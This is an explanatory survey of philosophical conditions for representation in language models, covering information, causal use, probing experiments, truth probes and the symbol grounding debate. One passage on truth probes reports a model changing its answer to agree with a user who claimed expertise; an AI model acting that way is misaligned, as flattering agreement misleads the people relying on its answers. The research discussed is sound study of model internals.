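# Conditions for representation in language models: information, causal influence, structure and selection history

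## What representation means, and how a language model works

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state or object that is about something else. A road map is about a region, the sentence "it is raining" is about the weather, and many neuroscientists hold that certain patterns of activity in a rat's brain are about places in its surroundings. Since the 1970s, philosophers have proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something, mostly with people and animals in mind. These conditions are hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because such a model may have had contact only with text.

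*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a simple case in which a model receives the words "The capital of Poland is" and continues with "Warsaw". That word is about the city, at least for the person who reads it. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model is about the city. Between the prompt and the answer there are only numbers, which might stand for a city, for a word that tends to follow certain other words, or for nothing, in which case they are just steps in a calculation.

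### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Statistical relationship", in Williams's example, might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this quantity as

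P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model is given the text "The capital of Poland is" and assigns "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9. It spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary, with a little for "a" and "Kraków" and almost nothing for "banana". The software picks a token with a high probability, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a chatbot's whole reply.

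Most language models compute these probabilities with a design called the transformer. The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. At this stage, the list for "Poland" depends only on that token, not on the words "capital of" before it. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the list at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the context. A small neural network then transforms the result. After enough layers, the list at the position of "is" can depend on both "capital" and "Poland". The model turns the final version of that list into probabilities for the next token. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose experiment Williams describes, found that some models reach the answer by adding one particular list of numbers at certain layers,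 and that without this addition the output is "Poland".

The weights are the model's stored numbers. They determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same whatever the text is about. An activation is the temporary list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position while it processes a given text. When philosophers ask whether something in the model is about Warsaw, they usually mean the activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) state the strongest form of the hypothesis, which is that activations refer to objects in the world and have truth conditions. An activation with truth conditions is true if the world is one way and false if it is another.

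The weights come from training, which has two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes existing text, often trillions of words, and a training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −log P(actual next token). If the next word is "Warsaw", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, using natural logarithms, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This procedure does not check whether the text is true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

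Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on sample prompts with good responses. Human reviewers then compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers use that network's scores to adjust the model's weights. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding problems.

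Many current systems take images as well as text. Williams focuses on text-bound models, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text (apart from human feedback), because the doubt about whether a model represents Warsaw is strongest for them.

### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers routinely say that a model has representations, and they rarely mean anything controversial by it. They often use the word as a synonym for any intermediate activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) calls this usage "thinner" than the one current among philosophers of cognitive science. Baker, Lange and colleagues' *Use and usability* (2026) describes a thin sense of this kind, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents that thing, whether or not the information affects behaviour. In this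 sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

This usage is fine as engineering vocabulary. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend it on those terms and object only when researchers move from it to large claims about models capturing the structure of reality. But in the thin sense, the claim that a language model has representations is trivial. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, the word no longer explains anything. Yetman (2025) takes up this complaint in *Representation in large language models*.

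Baker and colleagues identify two things that the thin sense leaves out: error and definite content. If someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and then reaches to the left for a cup on the right, we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet activity in the visual system still varies with the cup's position as reliably as before, so it carries just as much information, and in the thin sense there is no error. The thin sense also fails to give a representation one definite content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, so in the thin sense it represents all of these.

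The thicker sense needs two terms. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In a street map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is the layout of the streets. In a language model, the usual candidate for the vehicle is a pattern of activations. Harding defines this pattern as the activations at a chosen layer and position, collected over a set of inputs, with one activation for each input. A single activation is a list of numbers that would reveal little on its own, because what it might represent shows up only in how the numbers change from one input to another.

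A vehicle's content determines when it is correct and when it is mistaken. A state misrepresents when it represents something as other than it is. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that misrepresentation is also representation, whereas information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire, is always true. The paper compares a thermometer with an ordinary rock. Both carry information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature, and a thing with a function can fail to perform it.

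Theories of representation have difficulty explaining how a representation can be wrong. In the standard example, which Millière and Buckner give, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then its content is "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. That conclusion cannot be right, and much of the disagreement among the theories is over how to avoid it.

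Error matters for explaining models too. Harding imagines a researcher who has trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation may be false, but it makes sense only if an activation can represent a word's part of speech and can sometimes misrepresent it.

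For this reason Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria for representation, alongside carrying information and using it. Yetman leaves it off the list because correct representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful behaviour. A driver whose map of Toronto is right about the highways and wrong about every other street will do well by keeping to the highways, and a driver with a flawless map will get lost by holding it the wrong way round. This is a fair objection to treating accuracy as the whole explanation of success. It doesn't count against the more basic idea that content sets a standard of correctness, since a map that is wrong about most streets falls short of that standard even if the driver does well with it.

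### Content about text and content about the world

BERT's supposed mistake about "waltzes" is a mistake about a word, so a state can have content, and even be wrong, when it is only about language. Showing that a model has representations in the thick sense therefore does not show that any of them has world-involving content, that is, content about things outside language. Williams's survey includes researchers' claims that language models represent linguistic items, such as tokens and parts of speech, and that they represent things in the world, such as places, dates and colours.

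To vary the Warsaw case, suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has barely spread and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw". The state behind that answer is now false if its content is that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but still true if its content is that "Warsaw" is the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw". The activations and the output are the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell from the output which content the state has. Williams uses the example to separate two accounts of the task a model performs, naming capitals or predicting words, but it works just as well for content.

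### Five candidate conditions

Because the output doesn't settle whether a model represents something, we need a theory of content. A naturalistic theory of content is an attempt to explain, in terms of ordinary physical processes, how a physical or computational state comes to be about something. It can appeal to causes, probabilities, structure or history, but not to someone who interprets the state, because the interpreter's thoughts are also about things and would need the same explanation. Some philosophers instead take representation to be a basic feature of the world that nothing else explains, and others think it depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set these views aside because it is hard to say how anyone would find out whether an AI system had such properties.

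The five conditions come from naturalistic theories of representation. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and later work by Marius Usher tie representation to information. Two conditions, one on causal power and one on reasoning, come from Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie developed the structural approach, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed teleosemantics, which appeals to biological function.

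| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for "Warsaw" | Best-known defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about what it represents | The activations vary with which capital is in question | Dretske, Usher |
| Use | That information causally influences what the system does | Changing the activations in the right way changes the answer | Fodor |
| Structure | Relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented | Activations for countries and cities stand in relations that match those between the places | O'Brien and Opie |
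| Selection | Evolution, learning or training retained the state because it carried that information | Training kept the weights that produce the state because the state tracked capitals | Millikan, Neander |
| Coherence | The states take part in reasoning that hangs together across contexts | The model's answers about Poland's government, maps and embassies fit with "Warsaw" | Fodor |

Philosophers use conditions like those in the table in different ways, so the table is not a simple checklist. If a condition is necessary, nothing can represent without meeting it, but meeting it may not be enough. Dretske's information condition is usually taken this way. If a condition is sufficient, anything that meets it represents, though something that fails it might still represent on other grounds. Yetman proposes four conditions, which amount to a more detailed version of information and use, as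 jointly sufficient, and stays neutral on whether any of them is necessary. This leaves open whether a model that met only three of the four would represent.

Harding takes a third position, treating information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation as building blocks that different theories will define and combine in their own ways, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. This has the advantage that researchers can begin experiments before philosophers agree, but they will need a theory to interpret a positive result. Harding allows that researchers who build and test models could, in practice, treat the criteria as crudely necessary and sufficient.

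Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the key conditions from each of the leading theories, in which case it matters less which theory is correct. This approach is sensible given how much the theories disagree, but it works only if the conditions hold of the same vehicle and for the same content. If one pattern of activations carried information about Polish geography while a different pattern, tied only to word frequencies, produced the answer, the model would meet the information condition and the use condition without having any single state that represented Warsaw. Some of the conditions also come in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to some extent, but argue that language models satisfy them to a greater extent.

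On naturalistic theories, a system such as a Roomba can have representations without understanding anything or being conscious. Yetman's standard examples of representations are states that people are not aware of having, such as the brain's map of its surroundings or its grammatical analysis of a sentence as a person listens. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but regard it as unsettled whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner report broad agreement that transformer-based language models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as the feedback loops known as recurrent processing. The five conditions for representation do not include such loops.

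## Carrying information about something

The information condition suits a naturalistic theory of content because something can carry information without an interpreter. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them. Philosophers disagree about how reliable such a link must be.

### Three definitions and one example

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a model's activations that is always either high or low. A feature here is a quantity computed from the list of numbers at one position. Half of the sentences the model processes have a plural subject and half have a singular one. The feature is high for 90% of the plural sentences and low for 90% of the singular ones.

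By Dretske's definition, this feature does not carry the information that the subject is plural. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, states it, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If a chess player knows that an opponent's knight can only be on one of two squares, then the news that it isn't on the first also carries the information that it is on the second. Someone without that knowledge learns only that the knight isn't on the first square. When the number feature is high, the probability that the subject is plural is 0.9 rather than 1, so the feature doesn't carry the information that the subject is plural.

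Dretske had three reasons for setting the threshold so high. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a state could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. If a state makes it 0.9 probable that the subject is plural and 0.9 probable that the verb is in the past tense, and the two are independent, the probability of both is only 0.81. Second, Dretske's xerox principle says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. This fails with a threshold of 0.9, because a feature in a later layer that matches the first feature 90% of the time, with independent errors, matches the subject's number only 82% of the time. Third, Dretske wanted people to be able to gain knowledge from information. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red.

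Few real signals meet this standard. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes objected to the requirement of probability 1. Dretske defended the requirement by holding certain background conditions fixed, such as a doorbell's wiring working properly. But Scarantino (2015) points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that children sometimes ring the bell and run away, so even with perfect wiring the bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

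Scarantino proposes that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, relative to background data d:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

Other philosophers, including Usher, count a signal as carrying information about a state only if it raises the probability of that state. The number feature meets both definitions, since a high value raises the probability of a plural subject from 0.5 to 0.9. But a feature that raised it from 0.5 to 0.501 would also meet them, so it helps to measure how much information a signal carries.

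The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Let Z be the property of interest, here the subject's number, and let h be the activation, which varies from sentence to sentence. The uncertainty about Z, called its entropy, is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing h reduces that uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Since singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing whether the feature is high or low reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits. Scarantino measures the information in a single signal by log₂ [P(z | h) / P(z)]. This is about 0.85 bits in the 90% of sentences where feature and subject agree and about −2.32 bits in the other 10%, so the average is also about 0.53 bits.

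Harding starts from mutual information in defining representation for language models. That seems right, because a definition that required perfect features would exclude most of what researchers find in activations.

### Information about a fixed fact

Mutual information requires a range of cases, and some facts don't vary. If Z is Warsaw's latitude, about 52 degrees north, then H(Z) is zero. There is no uncertainty to reduce, so no activation can carry information about Z. A single activation is also a constant, which is why Harding takes the vehicle to be a pattern of activations.

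The usual remedy is to vary the city. A researcher runs the model on texts about Warsaw, Lima, Oslo and many other places, lets Z be the latitude of the city mentioned, and measures how much information the activation carries about Z. Researchers have studied maps of space and time inside models this way. The activation for "Warsaw" then carries information about Warsaw's latitude only in the sense that Warsaw is one of the cities in the set.

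We could also consider a world in which Warsaw lies further south, people have written about it accordingly, and developers have trained the model on those texts. If the activation for "Warsaw" would be different in that world, it depends on where Warsaw is, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room. This dependence is closer to what most people would mean by information about Warsaw's latitude. But we cannot observe it directly by running one trained model, and it requires text to transmit information about the world.

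When only the city varies, any state that distinguishes the cities carries all the information there is about their latitudes, because each city has just one latitude. The model's embedding of the name "Warsaw" does this before the first layer has computed anything, as does the word "Warsaw" printed on a page.

### Why information is not enough

The printed word is an extreme case, but information is common elsewhere too. A tree stump's rings carry information about the tree's age, but the stump does not represent that age in the thick sense. Information also does not give a state one definite content, as the cell in the visual cortex showed. Dretske accepted this: whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. He contrasted this with the meaning of a sentence, which may be unique.

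Mutual information also lacks two properties that we expect of representation. The first is direction. The subject's number carries exactly as much information about the feature as the feature carries about the number, whereas a city does not represent its map. The second is dependence on accuracy, which was also missing in the case of the prism glasses. If the feature were low for 90% of the plural sentences and high for 90% of the singular ones, it would still carry 0.53 bits.

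The most serious difficulty, which the frog that snaps at a bee raises, is the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a version in which dogs usually cause a mental state X, but a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the content of X is "dog or fox", X is not mistaken when a fox causes it, and we could keep adding causes to the content until no errors were left.

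None of the three definitions solves this problem. On Dretske's definition, X does not carry the information that a dog is present, because the probability of a dog given X is less than 1. If only dogs and foxes cause X, it carries the information that a dog or a fox is present. If raising a probability is enough, X carries information about dogs even when the animal is a fox, but it also carries information about foxes, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either content. Mutual information measures the strength of a relation over many cases and does not assign content to any of them.

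The number feature is an example of this in language models. Suppose it fails to match the subject's number in exactly those sentences where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Millière and Buckner describe such sentences as a test of whether a model is sensitive to grammatical structure or only to the closest noun. A researcher who thinks the feature represents the subject's number will say that the model has misrepresented "keys" as singular. But the feature matches the nearest noun's number in every sentence, so it carries one bit of information about that number and only 0.53 bits about the subject's. If content follows the strongest correlation, the feature represents the nearest noun's number and is never wrong. The correlations alone are not enough to determine whether the feature is a faulty detector of the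 subject's number or a perfect detector of the nearest noun's.

A related problem concerns distance. A dog causes X by way of light and an image on the retina, and X carries information about both the image and the dog. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* calls solving this problem and the disjunction problem together "the hard problem" for theories of content that use only probabilities and causes.

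For a model that only processes text, the distality problem includes the question of whether its activations represent the text or the world. Warsaw affects what people write about it, which affects the tokens in the prompt, which in turn affect an activation. If each step preserves some of the relevant information, the activation may carry information about the city. But it also carries information about the text, so meeting the information condition is no reason to say that it represents the city rather than the text.

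Philosophers have tried to repair the theory by restricting which causes or correlations count. One proposal is that X means whatever causes it under normal conditions. This would exclude foxes in poor light but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not the image on the retina, which is also present under normal conditions. Dretske's own proposal, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, is that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be false later. This allows for error only if the learning period contained no foxes in poor light. For a model, the obvious learning period is training, and training texts contain plenty of sentences like the one about the keys. The encyclopedia reports no general agreement on any of the repairs.

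### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers usually test the information condition with a probe. To look for the subject's grammatical number, for example, they collect several thousand sentences and label each subject as singular or plural. They run the model on every sentence and save the activation at one layer and one position, often that of the last token. They set some of the sentences aside and train the probe on the rest, without changing the model's weights. Then they compare the probe's predictions on the held-out sentences with the labels. The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each value in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "plural" if the total is above a threshold.

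Testing a probe on held-out sentences helps rule out coincidence. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, and a probe can often find a combination that happens to fit its training sentences. Dretske excluded coincidences by requiring a lawful connection. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading does not depend on the temperature there. Success on held-out sentences is good evidence that the match was not an accident of the sample, though it does not establish a lawful connection.

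A successful probe also gives a minimum for the mutual information. If the probe assigns a probability to each label, its loss is the average of −log₂ P(correct label) over new sentences. As Harding explains, the expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), and therefore

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

A probe with a loss of 0.6 bits on the balanced sentences would indicate that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about the subject's number. A poor result establishes much less, because a better probe might find information that this one missed.

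Probes have read grammatical tense from activations, as well as the positions of pieces in Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. But a high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than how the model organises its activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Testing on held-out sentences does not prevent this, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

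A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on real parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. When they cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

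Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). The first-layer probes may have done well partly because individual words are easier to identify in that layer.

### Information that a simple reader can extract

Control tasks are necessary because an activation may contain almost everything about a text in some form. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Mutual information does not measure how well information is organised, since any reversible scrambling of the activation leaves it unchanged. An encrypted atlas carries as much information about latitudes as an ordinary one, but a reader without the key cannot use it.

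A trained model computes its activations from the text, so they can't have more mutual information with a property than the text does. But the model's layers can make that information easier to extract. The word "Warsaw" determines a latitude, but most readers would need to look it up. If a linear probe can read latitudes from a model's activations, including those of cities that were not in the probe's training data, then the model has already done much of the lookup.

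Some researchers therefore measure usable information, which is the information that a limited class of readers can extract. Xu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. It is a more demanding standard than mutual information, but the result depends on which readers we allow, and linear probes have no special status. Harding suggests choosing probes that resemble the rest of the model, so that each probe models a way the later layers could decode the information. Some evidence suggests that later layers decode linearly, and Harding treats linearity as a working assumption that evidence about a particular model could overturn. This is a sensible way to choose a probe, but a successful probe shows only that the later layers could extract the information, not that they do. Millière and Buckner call such evidence "merely correlational" for that reason.

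### Probing for truth

The truth of "Tripoli is a city in Libya" depends on Tripoli, whereas the grammatical number of its subject is a property of the sentence. An activation that carried information about truth in general would therefore be a promising candidate for having content about the world. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could distinguish true statements from false ones on topics absent from the probes' training data.

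Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Using simple statements on seven topics, they trained small neural networks, called probes, on six topics and tested them on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and the layer. It was highest on the statements about capitals, which overlapped heavily with those about cities. They then gave the probes a harder test, using negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

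| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements, after training on plain statements about other topics | Negated statements, after training on all plain statements and on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that guessed, or that merely failed to recognise negated sentences, would have scored around 50%. The probes that scored lower often gave a negated sentence the answer that was correct for the original. They might have been responding to whether the main words belong together, which adding "doesn't" hardly affects. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

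More recent work has partly overturned the result for negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the weakness lay more in the models than in the probes. Using eight Llama models and six topics, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks false statements above true ones. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

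Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient, but the improvement with more capable models is hard to dismiss. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, the probes' scores on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been relying on something the model learned in training.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the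 middle layers, which suggests that the model takes account of "not" only after several layers. This cannot fully explain the 2023 failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers. The age of their model is the more likely reason.

Probes remain less reliable when the model has to compute an answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes could detect whether these were true only in later layers, as with arithmetic, and they generalised less well as the number of steps grew.

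Probes for truth can also fail in conversation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on true and false statements of five kinds, including statements about logic, ethics and fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the sets of examples together did well on every set, including these cases, so the information was present and the narrower probes had missed it. This result does not show generalisation, though, because the combined probe had been trained on examples of every kind it was tested on.

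Some of the apparent success of truth probes may also come from superficial cues, such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) excluded many of these cues in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers were each followed equally often by "True" and by "False", so a probe could not succeed using the answer or the added word alone. After training on one set of questions, the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covered obscure people and things.

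These scores are well short of what a lie detector would need, but they are above chance for all three models. Small neural networks outperformed linear probes in five of the six transfers. Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason to be wary of neural network probes, which can memorise answers. Memorising would not have helped in these transfers, though, so the linear probes were probably missing some of the information.

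The probes may instead detect what people commonly say, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggested in 2023. This possibility is harder to rule out, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are confident of, and most of those are also widely believed. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, partly separates truth from popularity. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), methods based on a model's output scored only 0.44 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA, because the model produced the misconceptions with high confidence, while probes trained on labelled examples scored 0.80 to 0.94. The probes' advantage largely disappeared on ordinary question sets. The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence here that activations carry information about truth beyond popularity, although the probes may have learned to recognise misconceptions by some other trait that misconceptions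 share.

More accurate labels would not remove this ambiguity, because it arises whenever two properties coincide throughout the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where the true answer and the answer prescribed to the model coincide in this way. A probe trained on such data can fail later even though a different linear probe could still have recovered the truth from the activations. The same would happen with a probe trained on statements about capitals before Poland moved its capital to Kraków. In the training data, the true statements would also be the ones that most texts support, so the probe's accuracy would not show which property it had learned to detect.

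## Whether text can connect a model to the things it describes

One argument, if it is sound, makes probing results irrelevant to whether a text-bound model represents Warsaw, because such a model has never had contact with anything except text. It runs as follows:

1. An internal state represents a thing only if it has the right causal or informational link to that thing.
2. The states of a text-bound model have such links only to text.
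3. Therefore, its states represent nothing outside text.

Williams thinks this argument is strongest if causal and informational links are the only way for a state to get content about the world. It has less force against theories in which structure also helps determine content. But many philosophers accept the first premise in some form, and the second seems to follow from the model being limited to text. Two thought experiments have made the conclusion seem almost inescapable.

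### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines unfamiliar strings of characters with other unfamiliar strings. Harnad considers this difficult but possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. In the harder version, the learner has no first language and only the dictionary to learn from. Harnad thinks this is impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature.

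Harnad was criticizing the older kind of AI, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. His dictionary example is meant to show that the symbols in such a program have no meaning of their own, only the meaning people read into them. Definitions cannot give the symbols meaning if every symbol in the definitions also lacks it.

On Harnad's account, a word can get its connection to the world from other words, without direct contact of its own. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight could recognise a zebra at first meeting from the description "horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the same point about dictionaries. A reader who already knows enough of the defining words doesn't face an endless regress of definitions.

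A language model computes with lists of numbers rather than arbitrary symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that relating lists of numbers to each other is no better than relating symbols to each other. They make a similar complaint about Harnad's solution, which is to connect words to sensory states. A sensory state is also internal, so something has to connect it to horses. Harnad's answer is that horses cause it. If so, the causal link stops the regress, and the senses matter only because they provide that link.

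### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply Harnad's problem to language models through a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

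While A is making small talk, the octopus may pass as B, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus does not know what A means and can't help.

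Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and that intent is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Their claim is about understanding language, which demands more than representing an object such as a coconut, but the same reasoning would apply to representation.

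Part of Bender and Koller's case was a prediction about behaviour, which has failed. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Its attempts at "Three plus five equals" included seven, six and ten, and they argued that such sums were beyond any pure language model. Base models now complete that sentence correctly, and chatbots give sensible advice about bears and catapults. Bender and Koller had reasoned that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough octopus could instead form hypotheses about what is producing the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. There is some support for this from experiments in which small transformers learned to track the hidden process behind their training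 data.

Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus could not learn what words refer to. If someone showed it several objects, it could not pick out the one that "coconut" names. They make the same argument about a model that is trained on English text and also given a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two. The model couldn't answer questions about the photos, they argue, because the text contains no information about which things its words refer to.

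Later experiments suggest that text does contain some of this information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched a language model's word embeddings with a vision model's image embeddings without using any paired examples. They did this by comparing the similarities within each set. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "truck", then images of cats should be close to those of dogs and far from those of trucks. In a small ten-category test, they achieved up to 100% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten categories, the method classified 51.1% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

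Knowing a few word–image pairs also helps a great deal in matching new ones, as Harnad's zebra example would suggest. In a word-learning simulation by Aho and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp also describe, a program had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time after learning 21 pairs and about 90% after 83.

These results undermine the claim that form carries no information about reference. But in both cases a separate procedure did the matching, using images that a text-only model can't access, so the results don't show that the language model's own states refer to cats.

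### Causal chains that run through writers

A model that receives only text is still linked to the things the text describes, because those things helped cause the text. Warsaw affects an activation through what people write about it, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a chain like this may satisfy even a simple causal theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people rely on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, and we can think about him only because of a long chain of manuscripts, books and teachers.

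This analogy has a gap. Someone who knows uranium only by testimony has still handled metals and felt heavy things, so on Harnad's account the word "uranium" can inherit its connection to the world as "zebra" does. A model trained only on text has no such experience to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call the models' complete dependence on human mediation "a substantial difference" from the biological case. The uranium example shows that some states can get their content through testimony, but not that all of a system's states could.

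The sceptic still needs a reason for requiring some direct contact, and the dictionary regress does not provide one. A causal chain through writers leads out of language, because the people who wrote the definition of "horse" had seen horses. The better objection is that such chains are too common to establish representation. The word "Warsaw" on a printed page also lies at the end of a causal chain from the city, but the page does not represent anything in the thick sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and regard causal links as the easiest part of their case because they are so common.

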